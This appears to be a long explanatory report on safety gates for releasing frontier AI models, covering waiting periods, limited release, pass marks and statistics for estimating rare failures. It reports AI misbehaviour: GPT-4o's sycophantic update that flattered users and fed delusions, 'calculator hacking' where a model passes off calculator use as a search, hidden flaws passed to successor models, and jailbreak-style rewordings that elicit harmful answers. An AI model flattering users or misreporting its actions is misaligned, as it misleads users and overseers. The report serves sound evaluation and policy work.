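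After testing, a model moves into ordinary internal work, where protection may be weaker than the public would expect. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, quotes the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning as saying that often "internal safeguards have not been deployed." Anthropic did introduce a gate at this point for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model. It was a 24-hour alignment review before wider use by agents inside the company. The company's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) acknowledges that the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, in monitored internal use. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the company found it hard to test long tasks on a network in so short a time. The attack at Hugging Face began three days after the agents started work, so a 24-hour review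 of the same experiment would have ended before it.

### Waiting periods

A waiting period is a minimum time between the end of training, or the saving of a particular version, and a given use of the model. It guarantees testers some time, regardless of commercial pressure. Waiting doesn't itself test the model, so a waiting period is a full gate only if bad results during the wait can extend it.

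Anthropic now waits 14 days after training each model before it lets the model do research aimed at making future models more capable. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) suggests 60 to 90 days for legislation. The rule targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human involvement. If a model with a hidden flaw helps train its successor, it may pass the flaw on before anyone notices.

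The researcher Anna Wang worked out a more detailed version in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026), published on 11 November:

1. A legislature sets the wait at X calendar days. Wang would start at 10 and perhaps raise it to 90, because some problems, such as those involving large groups of agents or very long tasks, take longer to surface.
2. The developer saves versions of the model throughout training. For each version it may want to use, it sends an auditor a hash, which is a short fingerprint computed from the exact weights.
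3. For the next X days, staff may use that version only for safety testing. They may continue to train it in the meantime.
4. After X days, staff may put that exact version to other work, including research.
5. In an emergency, the auditor can release one named version early to deal with a specific incident, for example a repaired model that could counter a harmful one. The legislature or a standards body then confirms or revokes the exception.

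The fingerprint lets the auditor check which version the company is using without holding the weights. If an engineer changes a single weight, the fingerprint no longer matches. Today, as Tang (2026) points out in *Safety Cases We Can Check — Together!*, outsiders generally cannot confirm that the system a company tested is the one it released. But the fingerprint covers only the weights, so the auditor would also need a record of the tools, instructions and filters around the model.

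Wang's rule delays access to new versions but doesn't stop it. Suppose Model A's developer saves a version of the successor every 5 days and X is 10. The version from day 0 becomes available on day 10, and the version from day 5 on day 15. Staff still get a better model every 5 days, but each one is 10 days old when they get it. Wang decided against also blocking the training of the next version, partly because developers would then submit fewer versions for testing.

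#### Is the wait too short?

The lag is also why some critics think waiting periods achieve too little. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the rule in a forecasting model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a research group. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The delays are this small because research continues with the best model that has already finished its wait, which is only slightly worse. Both are far shorter than the "extra year or two" that Amodei, in his earlier essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), hoped slowing down might gain. Lifland (2026), replying to Amodei for the AI Futures Project, thinks many years are necessary, which would require an agreement with China.

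These figures depend on one forecasting model, but the reasoning behind them is sound. They weaken the case for using the wait to slow the whole field. They matter less if the wait is meant to find faults before a model does important work, in which case it should last as long as the tests take. Anthropic's two weeks looks short by this standard too. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes the EU's Code of Practice, under which at least 20 business days (four weeks) is appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods.

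Another option for people who mainly want to slow AI progress is to cap the share of computing power that a company may spend on capabilities research. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026) rates caps as about as good as waiting periods or slightly better. It favours combining the two because a cap slows research immediately, while a waiting period has more lasting benefits.

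#### Is it too costly?

During the wait, a company has paid for a model that it can hardly use, and a competitor that faces no such rule may catch up. Amodei replies that the law should bind every frontier company in the country, and that export controls on chips and better security should keep China from closing the gap. Staff can also keep working with the previous model, which limits the setback. A critic can't consistently claim both that a 60-day wait hardly slows research and that it would cripple the companies. A delay could still do harm if the new model was safer than the old one, which is why Wang includes an emergency exception.

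#### Which models count?

Wang's rule covers any version of a model that is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. It exempts harmless models by setting a minimum level of capability, and it penalizes developers who wrongly claim the exemption. A rule that covered every saved version of every small model would give the auditor too many filings to handle, and one that covered only "new models" would encourage companies to call each model an update.

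Comparing each version with the last one that had to wait stops a company from avoiding the rule through a series of small updates. Suppose "substantially" better means 5 points on a capability index and each update adds 2. No update is 5 points better than the one before it, but the third is 6 points better than the last model that waited, so it has to wait too. Someone still has to choose the index and the threshold, and a developer could keep its score down by testing half-heartedly, in which case the penalty helps only if someone finds out.

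#### Should the public go first?

Patel (2026), a podcaster, proposes in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* that no model should help build its successor until the public has been able to use it for at least 90 days. Yedidia (2026) summarises the argument in *Dwarkesh on public model release*: public release is risky, but less so than letting the model improve AI, and a company should take the smaller risk first. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, also wants companies to use only publicly released models for their internal research, partly so that outsiders can see how fast AI is advancing.

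The essay *Beware delaying public deployment* recommends against delaying a model's public release unless development and internal use slow down as well. If gates hold back only the public release, the company keeps improving its models with systems that nobody outside has seen, and the gap between internal and public models grows. An earlier flawed model might then shape the goals of a model capable of seizing power before that model reaches the last gate.

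This is a good argument about losing control of AI, but a weaker one about misuse. A model that can break into well-defended networks is more dangerous in the hands of millions of strangers than a few hundred employees, at least for the first few months. The essay accepts that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term. The stricter gate therefore belongs before internal research if tests point to unreliable behaviour, and before public release if they point to a skill that criminals want.

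### Limited release as a conditional pass

A developer that is unsure about general release can let a few customers use the model under conditions, relying on lower exposure in place of some safeguards. On general release, Model A receives 10 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are attacks, and filters that stop 99% of attacks let 10 through. If the developer instead serves selected organisations that send 100,000 requests a day, and attackers are as common among them as among the public, it receives only 10 attack requests a day, so no more than 10 can succeed even without a filter. Careful selection of customers should lower the number further, although one bad actor with unfiltered access could do more damage than many who receive a single answer each.

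Anthropic used this approach for Claude Mythos Preview. Its staff began using a first version on 24 February 2026, and the company announced the model on 7 April. It did not release the model to the public but gave selected partners access through Project Glasswing. The AI Security Institute's results show why it was cautious. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed 73% of expert-level hacking tasks that no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to take over a simulated company network in a 32-step exercise that would take a person about 20 hours, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

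Anthropic later offered Mythos 5 on similar terms. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the programme is by invitation and serves defensive security work. In this programme, Mythos 5 runs without the safety filters built into Fable 5, its generally available counterpart. Filters would wrongly flag many things defenders need to do as attacks, so controlling who has access suits defenders better than controlling what they ask.

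A limited release also gives the developer evidence for the next gate, because organisations use the model for real work. The evidence is partial, since invited security teams use the model differently from the public and have little reason to try jailbreaks. A conditional pass can also continue with no decision about wider release. Four months after its first internal use, Mythos Preview was still not public. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that the model posed no significant risk of global catastrophe and that Anthropic should have released it soon after training. Disagreements about when to release a model are easier to settle if the developer states at the outset which results would widen access, which would end it, and when it will decide.

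### General release and published weights

At the gate before general release, more evidence is available than at any earlier gate, and the number of possible misusers is about to grow from hundreds to millions. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused general releases of new frontier models in November 2026 so that safety and security could keep up.

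This gate must be stricter if the developer can't take the model back. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can tighten the filters, close accounts or switch the model off. If it publishes the weights, it can't recall or repair the copies, and later discoveries, such as better tools built around them, may make them more dangerous.

The expected number of successful attacks after a mistaken pass is

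$$N = q \times r \times t$$

where $q$ is the chance that the gate passes a model it should have blocked, $r$ is the number of successful attacks a day if that happens, and $t$ is the number of days they continue. Suppose Model A's filters turn out to stop only 90% of attack requests, so that 100 a day succeed, and the developer withdraws the model after a week. That makes 700 successful attacks. With published weights, users can remove the safeguards, so all 1,000 attack requests a day succeed. If the copies stay in use for two years, the total is 730,000.

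If the gate has a 1 in 10 chance of making this mistake, the expected number for the hosted model is 70. To keep the number about as low for published weights, the chance of a mistake would have to be about 1 in 10,000. Monitoring and later correction can't help once the weights are published, so the gate before publication has to be about a thousand times more reliable in this example. Before publication, testers also have to test the model with its safeguards removed and with the best tools they can give it.

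Publishing weights can still be justified. For a model with little dangerous capability, $r$ is close to zero even without safeguards, and outside researchers gain a great deal from studying it. A developer can also host a model for some months first and publish the weights only if the record of use is good.

### Changes to a model already in use

A company may update a deployed model every few weeks. Putting every update through the full gate would delay useful fixes, but if updates were exempt, the model in use would gradually become one that nobody had tested.

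The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faced the same problem with medical devices that contain AI, such as software that looks for signs of a stroke on brain scans. A manufacturer normally has to apply again before it makes a significant change to a device. In December 2022 Congress gave the agency explicit authority to approve certain future changes in advance, through what it calls a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's final guidance for AI devices, from December 2024, asks for three parts:

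- a description of the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make
- a protocol for making them, including the data, the retraining method, the tests and the results that an update must achieve
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, one by one and together.

The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then release an update without a new application if the update follows the plan and passes its tests. If the update fails, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan, and a change outside the plan generally needs a new application. For example, the maker of the stroke software might get advance approval to retrain it on images from a new type of scanner, if the retrained software still finds at least 95% of strokes in a fixed set of test scans. The maker could not use that plan to make the software diagnose tumours.

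Under a similar plan, agreed in advance, the developer of Model A could retrain it on recent code or loosen a filter that blocks too many legitimate requests, as long as the safeguards still stop at least 98% of trial attacks and the model's hacking scores stay within the range already tested. Connecting the model to a terminal would fall outside the plan, so the model would have to go through the full gate again.

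The 98% minimum has to stay fixed. Suppose the safeguards stop 99% at first and each update lowers the figure by half a percentage point. If the plan only required each update to be within one point of the previous one, ten updates could lower the figure to 94% without breaking a rule. With a fixed minimum, the third update fails because it lowers the figure to 97.5%.

It is easier to approve updates in advance for a stroke detector than for a general-purpose model. The detector has one job, and doctors can check its answers against later diagnoses. Retraining a general-purpose model on code might also make it better at deceiving people or at some other task the approved plan didn't cover. A plan for a general-purpose model should therefore cover only narrow changes and require a short test for unexpected abilities after each one. It should also expire after a set period, so that the model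 goes through the full gate again even if every update has passed.

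## How is a pass mark set, and how much testing does it take?

Model A's safeguards have to stop at least 98% of trial attacks. To defend that number, its developer has to decide how much harm is tolerable and work back from there to something testers can measure. A pass mark chosen because the current filter already reaches it would have little to do with the danger.

### From tolerable risk to a pass mark

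Other industries set limits on the likelihood of harm. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant, and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) collected such figures to see whether AI developers could use similar limits, called risk thresholds. AI companies had instead set capability thresholds, which don't specify how likely harm is to follow.

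To get from a risk threshold to a pass mark, someone has to model the steps between a model's answer and the harm. Suppose a regulator would accept at most a 1 in 100 chance per year that Model A causes a major cyberattack that would not otherwise have happened. Model A receives 365,000 attack requests a year. If one successful answer in a million leads to a major attack, the limit allows 10,000 successful answers a year:

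$$\frac{0.01}{0.000001} = 10{,}000, \qquad \frac{10{,}000}{365{,}000} \approx 2.7\%$$

The safeguards would have to stop about 97.3% of attack requests, which a cautious developer might round up to 98%. But this figure depends on the chance that a successful answer leads to a major attack, which few people would claim to know to within a factor of ten. If the chance is one in 100,000, the limit allows only 1,000 successful answers a year, and the safeguards would have to stop 99.7% of attack requests.

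Koessler and colleagues regard this kind of uncertainty as the main argument against risk thresholds. There are few past incidents to learn from, and a company that wants to release a model can choose assumptions that produce a low estimate. There are also strong arguments for risk thresholds. They concern the harm itself and can use the same unit for cyberattacks and biological weapons, which helps a company avoid spending heavily on one danger while neglecting a larger one. Setting a limit in advance also makes it harder to decide afterwards that whatever the tests found was acceptable.

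Koessler and colleagues conclude that companies should use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions about a model. Until risk estimates improve, they think the estimates should inform these decisions but not determine them.

A capability threshold doesn't remove the uncertain step, however, because anyone who settles on 98% has assumed something about how often a successful answer leads to an attack, even if they didn't write it down. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* argues that a company without an explicit risk tolerance sets one implicitly through its choice of safeguards, where outsiders can hardly examine it. It goes further than Koessler and colleagues by asking companies to state their tolerance, use risk modelling to match each level of danger with enough protection to keep the remaining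 risk within that tolerance, and pause if they can't reach that protection. All twelve companies it assessed scored below 25% on defining a tolerance.

A tolerance also has to specify which dangers it covers. American regulators once limited the risk from a rocket launch to 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which is about the sum of the old limits. Likewise, if Model A's developer sets separate pass marks for cyberattacks and biological weapons, the risks those marks allow must add up to no more than the total it will accept.

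### The cost of being wrong in each direction

Tests leave some doubt about whether a model meets its pass mark, so the developer also needs to know how much doubt should block a release. Suppose a false pass, which releases an unsafe model, costs $L$, and a false block, which holds back a safe one, costs $B$. If $p$ is the probability that the model is unsafe, releasing it has an expected cost of $pL$ and blocking it has an expected cost of $(1-p)B$. Blocking is cheaper when

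$$pL > (1-p)B, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{B}{B+L}$$

If a month's delay costs 10 million dollars and a false pass costs 990 million, $L$ is 99 times $B$ and the developer should block the model when $p$ exceeds 1%. The developer would therefore block a model that is 98% likely to be safe. If a false pass cost only nine times as much as a false block, the limit would be 10%.

The rule assumes that the developer can only release the model to everyone or to nobody. A limited release lowers $L$ and gives up only part of the benefit, so it can be the better choice when $p$ is near the limit. The developer can also test more, since an extra week of testing may do little harm and change $p$ a lot.

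The people who pay for the two mistakes are mostly different. The developer bears much of $B$, as lost sales and ground lost to competitors, and its customers bear the rest. The victims of an attack bear most of $L$, and many of them may never have used the model. Suppose the developer expects to pay a tenth of $L$ through lawsuits and damage to its reputation. Its own calculation then gives

$$\frac{B}{B + 9.9B} \approx 9.2\%$$

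If $p$ is 5%, the developer gains by releasing the model even though the public would be better off if it didn't. This can happen even when everyone is honest about the test results. Koessler and colleagues prefer regulators to set the acceptable level of risk, because companies don't bear all of the harm. But a regulator that takes $B$ from the company's accounts will set too strict a limit, because it misses benefits such as scientific advances, which may not appear in revenue.

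People who agree on the facts may still disagree about $L$, because they value future generations differently or because some think one large accident is worse than many small ones. The Dutch nuclear industry's limits reflect the second view. The limit is 1 in 100,000 a year for an accident that kills 10 people and 1 in 10 million for one that kills 100, so an accident with ten times the deaths must be a hundred times less likely. In a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, limits for accidents with 1,000 deaths range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year across industries and countries. Someone who thinks an AI model might cause human extinction, and treats that loss as unlimited, gets a limit of zero from the formula, and no amount of testing could show that the model meets it.

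### What a run of clean tests proves

Suppose Model A's safeguards fail on a fraction $f$ of attack requests. The chance that $n$ independent tests all come out clean is $(1-f)^n$. This chance falls to 5% when

$$(1-f)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad f \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call $3/n$ the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ tests would be less than 5%.

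After 3,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 in 1,000. Model A receives 1,000 attack requests a day, so it could still fail about once a day. To show that fewer than one attack a year gets through, the developer would need about 1.1 million tests without a failure, three times the 365,000 attacks Model A receives in a year.

The same arithmetic applies to published results. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) mentions a study in which a version of OpenAI's o4-mini never misgraded anything in 2,800 runs. By the formula, it could still do so as often as about once in 930 runs. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), which measures how often models fail at simple mathematics, reports an upper bound of 5.3 in a million for a model that made no mistakes on a million questions. This is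 higher than the formula's 3 in a million because it uses a confidence level of 99.5% instead of 95%.

Model A's 98% pass mark is much easier to test because it allows 20 failures a day. About 150 test attacks are enough if the safeguards stop them all. But a small test that allows no failures would also block many good models. The table compares three tests, each with at most a 5% chance of passing safeguards that stop exactly 98% of attacks.

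| Number of tests | Failures allowed | Chance of passing if safeguards stop 98% | Chance of passing if safeguards stop 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 149 | 0 | 5% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 12 | 4% | 79% |
| 2,000 | 29 | 4% | 98% |

With 149 tests, a developer whose safeguards really stop 99% of attacks would fail nearly four times in five. The larger tests don't make a false pass much less likely, but they nearly eliminate the risk of wrongly failing such a developer. A company that complains about a strict gate can therefore often improve its chance of passing by paying for more tests.

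All these figures assume that the tests resemble real requests and are independent. If the 3,000 tests consist of 100 prompts with 30 variants each, and the variants of each prompt always succeed or fail together, the developer has in effect run 100 tests. The bound is then 3%, or 30 failures a day.

Rewording a prompt can also greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had a model reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways. The rewordings generally kept the meaning and were not designed as jailbreaks. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. Repeating a request can also produce a harmful answer, because language models choose their words partly at random. When the researchers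 took only Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely reply, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 requests. When they sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. A gate that tries each prompt once can therefore miss a weakness that an attacker would find by asking repeatedly.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A developer that can't run a million tests can try to learn more from each one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that a refused prompt may still be close to succeeding. It defines a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that a random answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A prompt that works once in 1,000 attempts and one that works once in a billion would probably both look safe in a single test, but the first is much more likely to produce the behaviour.

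The method has four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability $p$ for each prompt in the test set. For one fixed harmful sentence, the researchers can calculate $p$ directly from the probabilities the model assigns to each word.
2. Convert each $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, which rises as $p$ rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that exceed it. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, gives reasons to expect roughly a straight line here.
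4. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected after release.

For example, suppose that 1 prompt in 100 has at least a 1 in a million chance of succeeding, and 1 prompt in 1,000 has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance. The logarithm of $p$ has halved, and on a straight line it halves again each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Halving the logarithm is the same as taking the square root of $p$:

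$$\sqrt{0.001} \approx 3.2\% \ \text{(10,000 prompts)}, \qquad \sqrt{0.032} \approx 18\% \ \text{(100,000 prompts)}$$

The developer may never have seen a harmful answer, but it now expects one prompt among 100,000 to produce a harmful answer almost 20% of the time.

Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast how likely the most effective prompt among 10,000 to 90,000 was to get the instructions. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. The average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

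In the researchers' experiments, the deployments were at most a thousand times larger than the test sets. If the method held over the same range for Model A, 1,000 prompts would cover a million attack requests, or nearly three years of use. But the researchers drew the test and deployment prompts from the same source, whereas real attackers change their methods.

Even without such a change, the forecast can fail badly. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied it to prompts from real users that the dataset marked as toxic. They forecast the highest chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models. This can happen because the scores may not follow a straight line beyond the test set, or because the test set may be missing a rare kind of prompt. In one of their constructed experiments, especially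 effective attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of them, but a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. Extending a line through the scores of the other prompts can't predict how well those attacks will work.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself so that its worst failures are easier to forecast. This reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in their two main experiments, but only by a factor of about 3 on the real prompts. The technique is awkward to combine with a gate because, as they acknowledge, training a model against a risk score may lower the score without making the model safer. Testers would therefore need other measurements that the training never used.

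#### Making failures common first

Several methods from 2026 don't extrapolate from near misses. They make a failure common enough to count, then calculate how rare it is in the original model. Angell and colleagues build an unsafe copy by adjusting the model's internal activity while it answers. Suppose 50 of the copy's 500 answers are harmful, and the original model was a thousand times less likely to give each of those 50. The estimated rate for the original is

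$$\frac{50}{500} \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} = \frac{1}{10{,}000}$$

Statisticians call this importance sampling. Testing the original 500 times would probably have produced no failures. In the experiments, the method matched the results of ordinary sampling with a tenth to a twentieth as many samples.

Reichherzer and colleagues create their unsafe version by reversing safety training. They compare a model's word probabilities before and after the training, then shift the probabilities back past their starting point until failures are frequent. In their main example, they trained the model Qwen3-8B to write code that compares two secret passwords without leaking information through its running time. The model typically made no mistakes in 2,000 runs, either before or after the training, so direct tests couldn't show whether the training had helped. Their method estimated failure rates down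 to about 1 in 100,000 from roughly 1,000 labelled runs. Of its 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rates measured in much larger direct tests.

This method is much more accurate than the Jones forecasts, but its task is narrower. It estimates how often a model fails in a predefined way on a preselected set of prompts. It also needs the word probabilities of both versions, which are available to a developer but not to a customer with an ordinary account.

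*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that outsiders can use because it needs only the model's replies. It generates random prompts, keeps those with the worst results, searches for similar prompts, and repeats. If each round keeps the worst tenth, and 30% of the prompts after three rounds cross the danger threshold, the estimated probability of crossing it is $0.1^3 \times 0.3$, or 3 in 10,000. Eshra and colleagues tested the method on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using as few as 200 evaluations to find prompts that made the models produce extremely long answers. They warn that the estimate applies to artificial prompts and shouldn't be read as a failure rate in real use. It can help a regulator compare two models, but it can't show that either meets a limit of one failure a year.

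#### Replaying real conversations

Real conversations are a better guide to ordinary use. OpenAI takes recent ones, removes the old model's last reply, and has the new model write another. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the rates estimated this way were typically off by a factor of 1.5. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and later found 35.2, about 21 times as many.

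Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as in the previous model. Where the rate changed by at least half, they beat that assumption in 8 of 11 categories, and those changes are the most important for a gate to catch. But OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At 10 million requests a day, that is 50 cases a day. Model A's developer would have to act at 30 successful attacks a day, so the replay could miss a problem already serious enough to restrict the model.

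The choice of method should also reflect how harmful each of the two mistakes would be. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found that, in small models, the most accurate estimator depended on how they penalised errors. When they counted all errors equally, their new method often did best. When they penalised errors unequally to reflect the consequences for safety, methods that tended to overestimate the risk did better. If $L$ is 99 times $B$, a developer has good reason to prefer an estimator that usually overestimates the risk somewhat.

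### Margins for progress and error

A pass mark placed exactly at the danger level leaves no time to react. Training may continue after a test, and users may build better tools around a released model. Suppose a model becomes dangerous once it can complete hacking tasks that take an expert 16 hours. The developer tests every three months and needs another month to restrict a model, so abilities may grow for four months before the restrictions take effect. If the length of task doubles every $d$ months, the pass mark should be

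$$\frac{16}{2^{4/d}} \ \text{hours}$$

In a 2025 measurement that Reichherzer and colleagues cite for software tasks, abilities doubled roughly every seven months. At that rate, the pass mark would be 10.8 hours. If abilities doubled every three months, it would be 6.3 hours. To keep it at 10.8 hours, the developer would have to cut the four months to about seven weeks by testing more often or responding faster.

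This calculation assumes steady growth, and a sudden jump could use up the margin. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* recommends safety margins because dangerous capabilities may appear unexpectedly. Koessler and colleagues suggest a larger margin where the harm is more serious and harder to reverse.

The pass mark needs a separate margin for measurement error. If the limit is 1 failure in 100,000 and the estimate could be wrong by a factor of three, the developer should require an estimate of 1 in 300,000 or lower. In the experiments by Reichherzer and colleagues, 4 of 41 estimates were off by more than a factor of three, so this margin would sometimes be too small. A wider margin would block more safe models, and the cost $B$ limits how wide it should be.

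### Testing again until the model passes

The figures above also assume that the developer tests a model once. Suppose an unsafe model has a 5% chance of passing, and its developer reruns the gate with fresh prompts after every failure. The chance that it passes at least once in $k$ attempts is

$$1 - 0.95^k$$

This probability is 23% for five attempts and 40% for ten. An engineer with no intent to cheat might blame the first failure on a faulty test and the second on an odd batch of prompts, but not question a pass in the same way.

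Retesting can reverse the decision under the cost rule. Suppose 10% of the models that reach the gate are unsafe, and a safe model passes a single test 80% of the time. Among models that pass on a single attempt, the share that are unsafe is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.05}{0.1 \times 0.05 + 0.9 \times 0.8} \approx 0.7\%$$

This is below the 1% limit, so the developer should release a model that passes. If the developer allows up to five attempts, nearly every safe model passes, but so do 23% of unsafe ones. The share of unsafe models among those that pass rises to about 2.5%, so a pass is no longer good enough evidence for release.

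If the model hasn't changed, the developer should combine the results of all attempts, including the failed ones. If engineers have changed it, they need new prompts, since they may have repaired only the cases that failed last time. The developer can also decide in advance to allow five attempts and divide the 5% chance of a false pass among them, leaving 1% for each. A test that allows no failures would then need 228 prompts per attempt instead of 149.

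A developer can make the same mistake even if it tests each model only once. If it tests 20 unsafe versions saved from one training run, and the results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. The gate therefore needs a record of every version the developer tested, not only the one it wants to release.

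## Why can a model pass its gate and still do harm?

A gate can pass a harmful model by chance, but also because its test measures something other than the behaviour that does the harm. Repeating such a test only makes a misleading result more precise. OpenAI released a model after a mistake of this kind in April 2025.

### The GPT-4o update

The model was an update to GPT-4o, then the default in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that ChatGPT had 500 million users a week. The update made the model sycophantic. As well as flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat (2025) described widespread reports that it had supported delusions and destructive ideas.

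OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes much of the problem to a change in training. OpenAI trains its models partly by rating their answers and making highly rated kinds more likely. The update added a rating based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer, and OpenAI believes the new rating helped weaken the main one, which had kept sycophancy in check. The update combined this with several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself.

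OpenAI checked the update in several ways before launch. It generally did well on fixed sets of test questions, including those about behaviour. The safety evaluations, which could block a launch, mostly covered harm by malicious users and high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI also compared a small number of users' reactions to the update and to the existing model, and the users seemed to like the update.

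The only warning came from expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model. Some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, yet none of its release tests measured it. The company trusted its good test results over the impressions of a few testers, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

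OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. Staff watched early use and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they knew something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday they began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

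The trial with users was very unlikely to catch the fault because it relied on measures such as thumbs-up clicks, which the training had just taught the model to earn. Flattering people more would have raised the model's score.

OpenAI then made hallucination (stating invented facts), deception, unreliability and personality problems formal grounds for blocking a launch. It had previously used its tests for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. It also added tests for sycophancy and committed to blocking launches based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when users' ratings look good. That commitment would have given the experts' warning more weight in April, but someone still has to decide when an impression is serious enough to block a launch.

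### Tests unlike real use

GPT-4o gave its harmful answers in ordinary conversations, which don't resemble attack prompts or exam questions. The best-tested remedy is OpenAI's replay method, in which a new model answers recent real conversations before its release. Williams and colleagues compared it with an older test that used prompts that had caused trouble before. In 13 cases, the frequency of a kind of forbidden content later changed by at least half. The replay correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of those cases, and the older test in 7.

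A replay can also reveal faults that nobody thought to test for. An automatic audit of replayed conversations would have found calculator hacking (the fake web searches described earlier) before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to show it. Finding one fairly common fault is little evidence of how many others the audit would miss. In April 2025 a replay would probably have produced plenty of flattery, but a person or a program would still have had to recognise it as a problem.

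The method's worst forecast was wrong by a factor of 21, mainly because the replay software differed from the real service. Williams and colleagues calculate that if the software had matched the service perfectly, the largest error for that model would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging, because engineers can improve the software. They can do less about people using a more capable model for new purposes, which old conversations can't represent.

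Agents are harder to replay because they edit files and send requests to other computers. Letting an untested model do this on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict, so OpenAI had another model imitate those systems' replies. At first, a judge model shown a real and an imitated session picked the imitation as the real one 11.6% of the time. After OpenAI gave the imitating model the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a record of past replies and read-only access to some services, the figure rose to 49.5%, which is about chance.

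Outside testers don't have a company's private conversations, but they can use public ones. Forecasts based on WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. The WildChat forecasts are still accurate enough to reveal large differences between models.

### Questions the model has already seen

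A model may have been trained on the test questions or close variants of them. METR uses a set of tasks called HCAST to measure how long a task AI can complete. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that 64 of the HCAST tasks, about 34%, have public solutions. It is unclear how many of those 64 are among the 97 in METR's benchmark.

For a dangerous skill, memorised answers make a model look more capable than it is, so the likely mistake is a false block. For safeguards and good behaviour, the mistake is a false pass. Take a filter for Model A that stops 99.5% of the kinds of attack it has seen in training and 90% of new kinds. If 95% of the test attacks are familiar, the filter scores

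$$0.95 \times 99.5\% + 0.05 \times 90\% \approx 99\%$$

and passes comfortably at a pass mark of 98%. If half of the real attacks are new, it stops only about 94.8% of them. Of Model A's 1,000 attack requests a day, about 52 succeed instead of the 10 that the test led its developer to expect.

The same doubt applies to tests of whether models would resist human control. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring this, and that it is hard to tell whether training has only taught models to do well on companies' alignment benchmarks.

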